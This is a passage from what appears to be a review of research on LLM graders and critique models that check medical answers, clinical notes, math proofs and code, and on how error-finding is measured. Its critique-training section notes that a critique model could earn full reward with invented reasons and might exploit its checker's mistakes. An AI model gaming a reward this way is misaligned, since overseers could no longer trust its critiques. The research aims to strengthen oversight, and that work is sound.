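The same author found the opposite tendency with other graders. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations. A good answer would admit that information was missing, ask for it or avoid a confident conclusion. Four graders from four companies judged that 66 to 84 percent of 50 answers did so. One independent clinician put the figure at 52 percent and another at 70 percent. All four graders were more lenient than the first clinician, but at least one was stricter than the second.

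Instructions also change how strict a grader is. In the study of incomplete medical answers, Llama 3.3 caught none of the incomplete answers in one collection when it graded on a three-point scale. When given a few examples and told to search for missing information, it caught 51 percent. Its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.56, so most of the gain came from flagging more answers. On the same collection, GPT-5 Mini with a checklist caught essentially every incomplete answer, but its precision was 0.34, which is what a grader would get by flagging every answer, since 34 percent were incomplete.

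Some graders match clinicians well on overall scores. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to score conversations between simulated patients and AI health assistants on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. It reports 79 to 93 percent "adjacent agreement" with clinicians, which normally means scores at most one point apart. This was at least as high as the agreement among the clinicians. High adjacent agreement is easy to reach, because a grader that gave every conversation a 4 would be adjacent to every 3, 4 and 5. The measure also can't show whether the panel and the clinicians lowered their scores because of the same passages.

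### How much the experts agreed with one another

The experts in CounselBench agreed much more about whole answers than about single sentences. Li and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.75 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for toxicity. But a second expert flagged only 102 of the 453 sentences that at least one expert flagged as incorrect, 111 of the 453 flagged for toxic language, and 61 of the 451 flagged for medical advice.

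People can therefore show the same pattern as graders, agreeing on a score while pointing to different sentences. The survey's design somewhat exaggerates the disagreement over sentences. The survey asked experts for passages that supported their ratings, so an expert who copied out one bad sentence had not necessarily approved the rest. An expert who wrote "all of it" counted as flagging every sentence. When an expert paraphrased a passage, the researchers often couldn't match it to a sentence, which may have hidden some agreement.

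Whether professionals saw improper medical advice in an answer also evidently depended a good deal on their experience. On 64 answers that professionals from every experience group had rated, those with one to three years of experience reported it in 19 percent of their ratings, compared with 2 percent for those with five to ten years and 8 percent for those with more than ten years.

This makes it hard to say what score to expect from a grader. A sentence entered the test only if at least two of five experts had flagged it, so on average each expert had flagged at least 40 percent of the sentences. By that comparison, every grader did worse than the experts on medical advice and toxicity, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well on factual errors. But the comparison favors the experts, because their own marks decided which sentences were in the test. A fairer test would score each expert against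 the other four, as researchers do when they compare graders with a panel. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

The native speakers who worked on *JuICE* overlooked many errors that they later accepted. Two speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, first marked each answer independently. The speakers marked an average of 2.3 errors per answer, and Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9. When speakers then reviewed the marks, they agreed with 84 to 91 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, depending on the country and language, but with only 64 to 87 percent of those made by another person. The written explanations that came with each mark may have persuaded speakers to accept some of Gemini 3 Pro's marks. Even so, if the reference list had included only the errors that speakers first noticed, many of the models' correct marks would have been counted as false alarms.

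Experts can also label carelessly. Afrasyab excluded one physician's labels from one of the reviews. The physician had called 6 percent of answers unsafe in an earlier set but 88 percent in this one, with nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. The exclusion was easy to justify because two other physicians had reviewed the same answers. In the Microsoft study, two annotators labeled 571 of the exchanges and resolved their differences with two further reviewers, but one annotator then labeled the remaining 679 alone. Mistakes in those labels would be much harder to notice.

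### What noisy labels change

Errors in the experts' labels affect some of these results much more than others. Suppose a share q of the sentences that experts marked are really faulty and the rest are sound. If a grader's true recall is r, and it flags sound sentences at a rate f, then

measured recall = q × r + (1 − q) × f

Claude Opus 4.7 had a measured recall of 0.24 in the sentence test, and it flagged about 1.6 percent of the unmarked sentences. At these rates, its true recall could be 0.80 only if about 71 percent of the marked sentences were sound. That is very unlikely, because the researchers kept an error only if everyone who reviewed it agreed.

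Claude Opus 4.7's recall would also stay low if people had overlooked real errors. Even if every one of its false alarms were correct, its recall would rise only to 0.29, because it raised so few of them. If both the grader and the people had also missed other errors, its true recall would be lower than that.

GPT-5's recall in the Microsoft study is less certain. GPT-5 raised 233 apparent false alarms, while the annotators assigned 146 harmful labels in total. If the annotators were wrong about a third of those false alarms, GPT-5's recall would be 0.66 instead of 0.48, and its precision would be 0.49 instead of 0.23. Many of the false alarms involved educational or historical framing, where reasonable people could disagree about the label. But 143 were reactions to trigger words in text that the coders considered safe, so it is unlikely that most of the 233 were correct.

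The result for toxic sentences in CounselBench could hold even if many of the experts' marks were wrong. If nine in ten were wrong, only 11 of the 111 marked sentences would really be toxic. The best grader found 3 of the 111, so it would have found at most 3 of the 11, and seven of the nine graders would still have found none. However, the effect of wrong marks can't be separated from the effect of the prompt's vague wording. The graders missed what the experts objected to, but they might have found more of it if the prompt had explained what to look for.

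Rankings of graders are less robust. In a second test, graders had to mark the erroneous spans themselves, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an F1 of 0.51, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.44. But a closely related model, Gemini 3 Pro, had helped find the errors. When *JuICE* counted only the errors that people had found, the two graders tied at 0.25, slightly behind Google's smaller Gemma 4 at 0.26. These F1 scores are low partly because real errors that only models had found now counted as false alarms. This does not affect recall, which was still no higher than 0.48 for any grader.

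Claims about leniency depend the most on which expert is chosen. The four graders that judged answers to shortened health questions look clearly too lenient compared with one clinician and roughly right compared with the other. The reasons for calling a medical answer incomplete may also depend on the expert, because most medical answers leave out many things that a careful reader could object to, and two clinicians might cite different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues did not measure how often they do. If two clinicians named the same core omission in 90 percent of cases, the graders' 24.6 percent would be a serious failure, but if they did so in 30 percent, the graders would agree with clinicians nearly as often as clinicians agree with one another. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting an error themselves, because they then know exactly where it is.

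## Tests in which exactly one sentence is wrong

Researchers can test a grader by taking a sound text, making one sentence wrong, and keeping both versions. The grader should flag the altered version and pass the original.

One such pair is the warfarin answer and a copy in which sentence 7 reads "If you forgot yesterday's tablet, skip it and take today's dose as usual." Both versions have the same topic, tone and referral to the warfarin clinic, and almost the same length. A grader that relies only on these cues will give both versions the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

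To catch the double dose and help someone fix it, a grader has to do three things:

- **Noticing:** it has to pick out sentence 7 as a sentence to check.
- **Judging:** it has to conclude that taking two tablets is dangerous.
- **Reporting:** it has to identify the sentence in a form that a person or a program can use, such as its number or an exact quotation.

Distinguishing these stages is useful because they call for different remedies, though a model may not work through them one after another. For example, medical knowledge mainly helps with judging, while numbering the sentences mainly helps with reporting. The studies below use planted errors to measure how well graders perform, though developers also plant errors to train critique models.

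### Flagging one clinical note and passing the other

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti tested whether 15 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, could tell if a clinical note contained an error. They used 680 pairs of notes from four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis, drug or bacterium. The models received one note at a time, so they could not compare the two versions.

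A grader can get both notes in a pair right, flag both, pass both, or get both wrong. The both-correct rate counts only the first outcome:

both-correct rate = pairs with the faulty note flagged and the clean note passed / all pairs

The both-correct rate exposes a weakness of F1. Suppose a grader answers "error" for every note in 100 pairs. It flags 200 notes, and 100 of them are faulty, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, which looks moderately good. Its both-correct rate is zero because it gets the clean note in every pair wrong.

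A grader that guesses at random on each note gets both notes right in 25 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that across the four test sets. The table shows five of the models, with two simple rules for comparison. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Grader | Faulty notes flagged | Clean notes passed | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
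| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28.0% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47% | 74% | 25.7% | 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23.1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 21% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 4.6% | 3% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with a coin makes the models look worse than they are. A coin gives the two notes different verdicts in half of all pairs, and gets both verdicts wrong in half of those pairs. The models gave different verdicts less often, but they were usually right when they did.

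Each pair has one faulty note and one clean note. If the grader gives both the same verdict, the pair adds equally to the flag counts for faulty and clean notes, so the difference between the two flag rates comes only from pairs with different verdicts. Qwen 3-32B flagged 69.4 percent of faulty notes and 48.6 percent of clean ones, a difference of 20.8 points. It got both notes right in 28.0 percent of pairs, so it must have got both wrong in about 7 percent. It therefore gave different verdicts in about 35 percent of pairs, and four in five of those were correct. The last three figures are approximate because some notes belong to no pair and others to several.

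Qwen 3-32B could therefore tell some faulty notes from clean ones, but in the other 65 percent of pairs the planted error did not change its verdict.

A model's flagging rate also varied with the language of the notes. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36 percent of the Chinese notes and 69 percent of the Japanese ones. Zhang and Beheshti tried a second prompt that told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. It raised some both-correct rates and lowered others, but at least 13 models stayed below 25 percent with either prompt.

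On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5 and 5.9 percent. They flagged about 95 percent of all notes, so a hospital that chose one of them for its high F1 would still have to check nearly every note.

Medical training seems to help with judging. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3-27B, judged both notes in a pair correctly more than twice as often as the general model. On the largest English set, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from August 2025, got both notes right in 42.3 percent of pairs, compared with 24.3 percent for the best open model. By the same subtraction, it gave the two notes different verdicts in nearly half of the pairs and was right in about nine in ten of those. Zhang and Beheshti tested no larger commercial model, so the low scores are weak evidence about the strongest graders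 now available.

### Citing the right sentence for the wrong verdict

The prompt also told the models to quote the words that were wrong, and to answer "no error" if they couldn't. Zhang and Beheshti then examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On average, the quotation from the faulty note overlapped the sentence with the planted error in 87 percent of these pairs on one English set, 69 percent on the other English set, 70 percent on the Chinese set and 42 percent on the Japanese set. Picking a sentence at random would have found the error 9 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the set.

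These models often found the incorrect sentence but reached the wrong verdict on the clean note. The usual complaint about graders is the reverse, that they reach the right verdict without finding the incorrect sentence.

However, finding the wrong sentence may not have required much understanding. The planted errors often concerned the diagnosis or treatment, which a model might quote from any note. On the largest English set, when models flagged both the faulty and the clean version of a note, they quoted the altered sentence from the faulty one about 70 percent of the time. They quoted the correct sentence from the clean one at least 38 percent of the time, and perhaps as much as 50 percent. If they had been responding to the error itself, they would have had much less reason to quote the correct sentence. Some of their apparent success at finding the wrong sentence therefore probably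 comes from a habit of quoting the most prominent medical claim.

The analysis also leaves out every pair in which the model passed the faulty note. It shows that a grader can cite the right sentence and still fail to judge it, but not how often graders notice errors overall.

### Errors that a grader fails to pick out

In *MedHal-Loc*, one detector did well on whole answers but located planted errors at about the chance rate. It often extracted no pair of medical terms that covered the error. Chen and colleagues found that a pair covered the error in 79 percent of statements when the error was a wrong biological mechanism, but in only 44 percent when it was an altered relation between two things. In one statement, the planted error was the word "Norway", and the detector extracted no pairs at all.

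Chen and colleagues attribute the detector's poor localization to these gaps, but it was also poor at judging the pairs it did extract. When at least one pair covered the error, the detector ranked such a pair as most suspect 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a random choice among its pairs. Extracting more pairs would therefore not have been enough for it to locate errors well.

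FAVA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to mark false spans directly, did much better. It marked a span that overlapped the error in 55 percent of statements, compared with about 19 percent by chance.

A general-purpose model receives the whole text, so no sentence is left out in advance, but the model still has to find the error. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how much harder this search makes the task. They took 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems whose steps human annotators had all marked as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by subtracting a term that the original added.

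In one task, the grader received the solution only up to the altered step and judged that step. In the other, it received the whole solution and had to give the number of the first faulty step or say there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Grader | Altered step flagged when shown | Original step wrongly flagged | Altered solution flagged | Original solution wrongly flagged | Altered step named exactly |
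|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

When the graders knew which step to check, they flagged 83 to 95 percent of the altered steps. When they had to find the step themselves, they named the right one in only 56 to 68 percent of solutions, though this was still far better than chance, since the median solution had 13 steps. When a grader flagged an altered solution, it named a step within two steps of the planted error 76 to 81 percent of the time, which is close enough to help a person.

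The graders also flagged 40 to 55 percent of the original solutions, so they often objected to sound steps. If the planted error is in step 8 but the grader wrongly objects to step 4, it will report step 4 as the first faulty step, even if it would have recognized the error in step 8. It then appears to have missed the planted error, when its actual mistake was misjudging step 4. On average, the graders named a step 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, which fits this explanation.

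A gap between judging steps and finding the first error also appears when the mistakes arise naturally. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of AI agents using tools such as web search. Human experts labeled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6 percent of the step labels but correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8 percent of records.

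Part of this gap comes from the labeling rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and never recovers. A grader that marks only steps 5 through 10 as wrong labels nine of the ten steps correctly but misses the first error.

Across models, accuracy on individual steps had a correlation of 0.90 with the score for finding the first error. Step accuracy is therefore a good guide to which model is better at finding the first error, but it overstates how often the model will find it.

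### Locations that a program cannot use

A grader may notice a sentence and judge it correctly, but describe its location in a way that makes the finding useless. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reporting an error. Eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, solved problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The researchers told each model which of its answers were wrong, so it did not have to judge that itself.

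In one version of the test, the model received its solution as numbered steps and had to give the number of the first faulty step. In the other, the solution was not numbered, and the model had to quote the exact words where the error began. A program then searched the solution for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and character encoding.

The program could not use 26.9 percent of the attempts to quote the faulty text, compared with 0.8 percent of the attempts to give a step number. Quotations failed 5 percent of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 58 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lowest and highest rates. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed 21 percent of the time, so size did not reliably prevent failures.

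Numbering seems to have helped the model mainly to report where the error was. Samanta and colleagues used the consensus of three Claude models as the reference for the first error in each solution. The model being tested pointed to that step or an earlier one, so that everything before the chosen point was sound, in 65.5 percent of attempts with numbers and 47.5 percent with quotations. Without the unusable attempts, the figures are about 66 and 65 percent, so failed quotations account for nearly all of the difference.

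That calculation could hide a small benefit to noticing or judging, because quotations may fail more often on difficult solutions. On solutions where both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25 percent of the time with numbers and 30 percent with quotations. This measure can also make both methods look better than they are, because a model that always picked the first step would never point past the error.

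An accurate quotation can still be ambiguous. If a grader quotes "take" as the error in the warfarin answer, a program will find that word in sentences 2, 3 and 7. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, encountered this problem in machine translation. In a set of English–German translations whose errors professional translators had marked, 21 percent of the marked spans appeared more than once in the text. Many were punctuation marks or short, common words.

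They trained the grader to add neighboring words to each ambiguous span until the longer string appeared only once. This raised F1 on the English–German set by only 0.08 points on a scale of 100, because the measure counts characters and ambiguous spans are short. In the grader's competition entry, these spans made up 22 percent of the marked spans but only 5 percent of the marked characters.

The problem can matter for safety even if its effect on F1 is small. All of the danger in sentence 7 could come from the three-character word "two". Researchers who ask a grader for quotations and match them automatically may also count some correct findings as misses.

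### Graders that can check a source

Graders can do well at all three stages when they have a reliable source to check. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested this with 300 questions that came with a collection of source passages. For each question, a language model changed one important claim wherever it appeared in the passages. For example, it changed a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35 percent. Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then wrote answers from the altered passages, and the same three graded the answers against the original passages.

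On the 275 questions whose alterations passed every quality check, the graders flagged 78 to 91 percent of the answers that had adopted the false claim, depending on which model wrote the answer and which graded it. When a grader flagged an error, 94.0 to 98.5 percent of the time it cited a passage that the researchers had altered. Each question had about 15 source passages, of which about three were altered on average, so a random citation would have been right roughly one time in five.

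These figures are much better than those for clinical notes or mathematics, but the task was easier. The graders could compare an answer with the original text instead of relying on their own knowledge, and they could report a passage by its number, which avoids the problems with quotations. The models were also newer, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from having the original text.

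The citation also identifies the passage that contradicts the answer, rather than the faulty sentence in the answer. The graders had to write out the false claim separately, and their wording contained the planted value in 71 to 84 percent of cases. Selvam and Ghosh attribute most of the remaining cases to paraphrasing.

The citation rate leaves out errors that the graders missed. Multiplying it by recall suggests that in about 73 to 88 percent of the answers with a false claim, the graders caught the claim and cited a correct passage. This is still a strong result, and someone who received a flag would usually know which passage to check.

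The study also showed that assuming exactly one claim is wrong can lead a test to misjudge a grader. The grader flagged some answers that avoided the planted claim. A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 were responses to a different, genuine error. Two others came from labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. One of the 22 answers credited a lease-accounting rule to changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, although the source attributed the rule to another body. A test that recognizes only the planted error would count this correct flag against the grader.

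### Planted errors and real harms

Most of these tests plant a false statement or an invalid step, but a harmful sentence can be true. For example, "Ibuprofen relieves headaches" is true and often useful, but it is dangerous advice for someone who takes warfarin, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

Researchers could adapt the paired design to such harms by changing the question instead of the answer. The person with a headache would mention taking warfarin in one version and say they take no other medicine in the other. The answer recommending ibuprofen would be the same in both. A good grader would flag it in the first case and pass it in the second, and the both-correct rate would be calculated as before. None of these studies built such pairs.

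An answer can also cause harm by leaving something out. Mittal and Arike tested a version of this by deleting steps from the mathematics solutions and asking the graders to score the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70 percent of the middle steps deleted, the three graders still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could also see the original solution and the deleted steps. These reference scores came from a model rather than from people, but the result suggests that graders can easily overlook missing material when the remaining text reads smoothly. They could overlook a missing warning in a medical answer in the same way.

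Planted errors may also be easier to recognize than natural ones. When o4-mini judged single steps in the mathematics test, it caught 93 percent of swapped numbers and 95 percent of swapped operators, but only 81 percent of the 37 steps that were reworded more extensively. The steps it missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught. Harmful advice usually consists of ordinary words, so a grader's success at spotting a wrong sign or number may overstate how well it would catch such advice.

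Chen and colleagues defend tests with planted errors as a minimum requirement, because a detector that can't find one isolated error is unlikely to find messier ones. This is reasonable when the planted and natural errors are of the same kind, but it doesn't carry over well to other kinds. A grader could fail the clinical test because it lacks the specialist knowledge to recognize the wrong bacterium in a note, yet still catch threats and slurs, which usually don't take such knowledge to recognize. Another could find every swapped number and still approve giving the ibuprofen answer to someone on warfarin.

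## Studies of models trained to write critiques

A critique model has to name a specific flaw, while a scorer can give an answer a low mark without explaining why. If the objection is to the double dose in the warfarin answer, a pharmacist can check it against the guidance. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", meaning enough evidence for someone else to check the claim.

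Critique models catch many flaws that people miss. They also report flaws that don't exist, and they reach some correct verdicts for the wrong reason. Most of the evidence comes from code and mathematics, where a flaw is easier to confirm than the harm in a sentence.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. They wanted to know whether a model that can tell an answer is flawed can also state the flaw.

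To measure the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to state them, the researchers had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious valid criticism. The gap is the quality of summaries chosen the first way minus the quality of those chosen the second way. A positive gap suggests that the model can detect flaws that it doesn't state.

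For example, suppose a model compares the warfarin answer with a corrected version. It rates the original 90 percent likely to be flawed and the corrected version 30 percent, so the first method picks the corrected version. But the model's critiques mention only unnecessary background in each answer. The second method then gives no reason to prefer the corrected version, and a person who read only the critiques would not learn about the double dose.

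The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. It can be negative because the second method includes an outside check that removes invalid critiques. The gap for summaries stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but also got better at detecting flaws. The gap may have shrunk in larger models for most of the artificial tasks, while for reading comprehension it moved in the opposite direction.

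A positive gap doesn't prove that a model has found a flaw and failed to mention it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries tend to have flaws. Like the referral to the warfarin clinic, this cue gives the model no specific flaw to state.

The critiques were still useful to people. In one test, writers hid a deliberate flaw in a summary, and other people looked for problems in it. These people found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with eight model-written critiques. The writers judged about the same share of their criticisms valid in both cases, 73 and 71 percent.

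### Training on planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, extended this work to code. Its training relied on people's rankings of critiques, and most of the code contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues collected the data in four steps:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug and described the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
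3. The contractor rated four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description.
4. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that this model rated highly.

The planted bug gave raters something definite to look for. They agreed more about whether a critique had caught it than about whether the critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When McAleese and colleagues trained critique models without planted bugs, the models did far worse on planted and natural bugs.

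CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred model-written critiques to the reviewers' more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63 percent of the time on naturally occurring ones. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers rather than to the best ones.

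Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques that were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

Help with finding bugs did not always lead to better decisions. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from two answers to a hard programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model gave them no significant help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but only one critique of each, and the critique models couldn't spot the bugs in these wrong solutions.

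To study the gap between detecting and stating a flaw, McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether code contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critique models caught the bug about 54 percent of the time. A model that has to name a specific flaw can therefore find one that a classifier misses, so a classifier is a poor measure of what a critique model could find.

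### Missed flaws and invented flaws

Longer critiques catch more bugs because they contain more comments that could identify one. The extra comments also create more opportunities for error, just as checking more sentences produces more false alarms.

Suppose a model lists its comments in order of confidence. The first identifies the planted bug 40 percent of the time, the second 15 percent, the third 8 percent and the fourth 4 percent. Assume that no two comments identify the same bug and that the code has no other bugs. Going from one comment to four then raises the chance of catching the bug from 40 to 67 percent, but it also raises the average number of invented problems from 0.6 to 3.3 and lowers precision from 40 to 17 percent.

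McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. They forced the model to start a comment by quoting a piece of code, generated four possible continuations and kept the two with the highest predicted ratings. After repeating this for four rounds, they had 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

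Suppose one critique has a single comment and a predicted rating of 2.0, while another has four comments and a rating of 1.1. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 2.1 to 1.5, but with a bonus of 0.5 the long one does, 3.1 to 2.5. The four settings in the study produced critiques with an average of two to five quoted passages. Critiques produced at higher settings identified more real problems but also included more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

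For a later code reviewer, OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They estimate the value of showing a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth showing when it is at least 21 percent likely to be correct. If a correct comment saves ten hours, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. A critique model that checks medical advice should therefore mention a possible double dose even when the comment is probably wrong, because catching a real one matters so much, as long as people keep reading the model's comments.

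When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Developers changed their code after 53 percent of the deployed reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. A separate recall test covered only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many others the reviewer missed.

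### From the right verdict to the right reason

*RealCritic* (2025) points out that some earlier benchmarks rated a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct. Later training methods and benchmarks check more of the critique, but differ in whether they check the location of a flaw, the explanation or both.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to critique mathematics solutions step by step. A larger model critiqued each step, then wrote a second critique that checked the step in a different way or looked for mistakes in the first. Yang and colleagues kept the solutions whose second-round judgments matched human labels, merged the two critiques of each step, and trained the smaller model on about 4,500 examples. They then rewarded it for giving the number of the first wrong step, or for correctly finding no error.

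The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for identifying the first wrong step in faulty solutions and one for accepting error-free solutions. Averaged over six test sets, it rose from 34 for the original model to 54 after the first stage and 67 after the second. GPT-4o scored 58. The score gives no credit for rejecting a faulty solution but misidentifying its first wrong step, as a score based on verdicts would. Neither the score nor the reward depends on the explanation, so the model could earn full credit for identifying the correct step and inventing a reason.

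A test of revised solutions gives some indirect evidence about the explanations. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 77 percent of 500 problems, then revised the solutions that a critique model had rejected. With DeepCritic's critiques, it corrected 7.0 percent of all its solutions and turned 2.0 percent from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy to 82 percent. With critiques from the original 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected only 1.6 percent and turned 2.4 percent from right to wrong, which left it slightly less accurate than before the revisions.

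*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of invented reasons. Its critique model lists the problems in a proof and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the model's reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's and on whether the output had the right format. If the expert gave a proof 0, a correctly formatted critique that also gave it 0 earned the full reward, even if every problem it listed was invented.

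Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems listed in a critique existed and justified its score. They multiplied the original reward by this model's rating, so a critique with the right score but invented problems could earn no reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so a test of the scores alone would have shown no improvement. However, the same model produced both the ratings and part of the reward, so the critique model may also have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

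This kind of check discourages inventing flaws more than missing them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar check to produce training data. The checking model is instructed not to evaluate the parts of a solution that the critique treated as correct. If a proof has two fatal errors, a critique that explains one and overlooks the other could pass.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts with full critiques on advanced proofs. Experts read 888 model-written proofs and marked the first fatal error in each invalid one, along with smaller, easily fixed errors. Eleven general-purpose models then judged the proofs. The benchmark scores each judgment twice, first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict, the location of errors and the explanation together.

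| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with adequate location and reason | Valid proofs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed the stricter test, compared with 8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5 was also much stricter with valid proofs. In one analysis, it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A model that objects to many trivial things will reject some invalid proofs without finding what is wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely did this, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs.

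Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model. The version rewarded only for correct verdicts rejected 67 percent of invalid proofs, compared with 72 percent for the version also rewarded for locating and explaining errors. The added rewards may therefore improve verdicts too, but the test contained only 94 proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Open-ended answers are harder to score because they may have several defensible criticisms. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the points in a model's critique with those in human critiques and calculates precision and recall. This checks the content of the objections, but it counts a valid point as wrong if it isn't in the human critiques. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training if it is relevant and useful and leads another model to a correct answer.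 A critique could pass without identifying exactly where the original answer went wrong.

### Confirming a bug and confirming a harm

Code allows a firmer test of both the verdict and the reason, because running a program can expose a bug. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code. Simulation confirmed that one design in each pair worked and the other failed. Twelve general-purpose models judged the designs one at a time without running them.

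Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but all twelve wrongly rejected some working designs, with rates from 2 to 59 percent. The best model judged both designs correctly in 95 percent of pairs. On the paired clinical notes, the best open model judged both notes correctly in 28 percent of pairs, although the models in that test were older and smaller.

The models usually had the right reason too. Mahmud had other models check all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts against the working design and the simulation results, and a person reviewed the explanations that the checking models called false. The explanation named the real defect in 94 percent of cases. Llama 3.3 was an exception, flagging 74 percent of the buggy designs but correctly explaining only 41 percent.

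Some models stated the flaw and still gave the wrong verdict. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, labeled a design "correct", then explained that the design computed the wrong function. The standard format put the verdict first, and moving the explanation before it raised the accuracy of three weaker models by an average of 8 points. A model's verdict can therefore miss a flaw that its critique would reveal, the reverse of the gap that Saunders and colleagues found in summaries.

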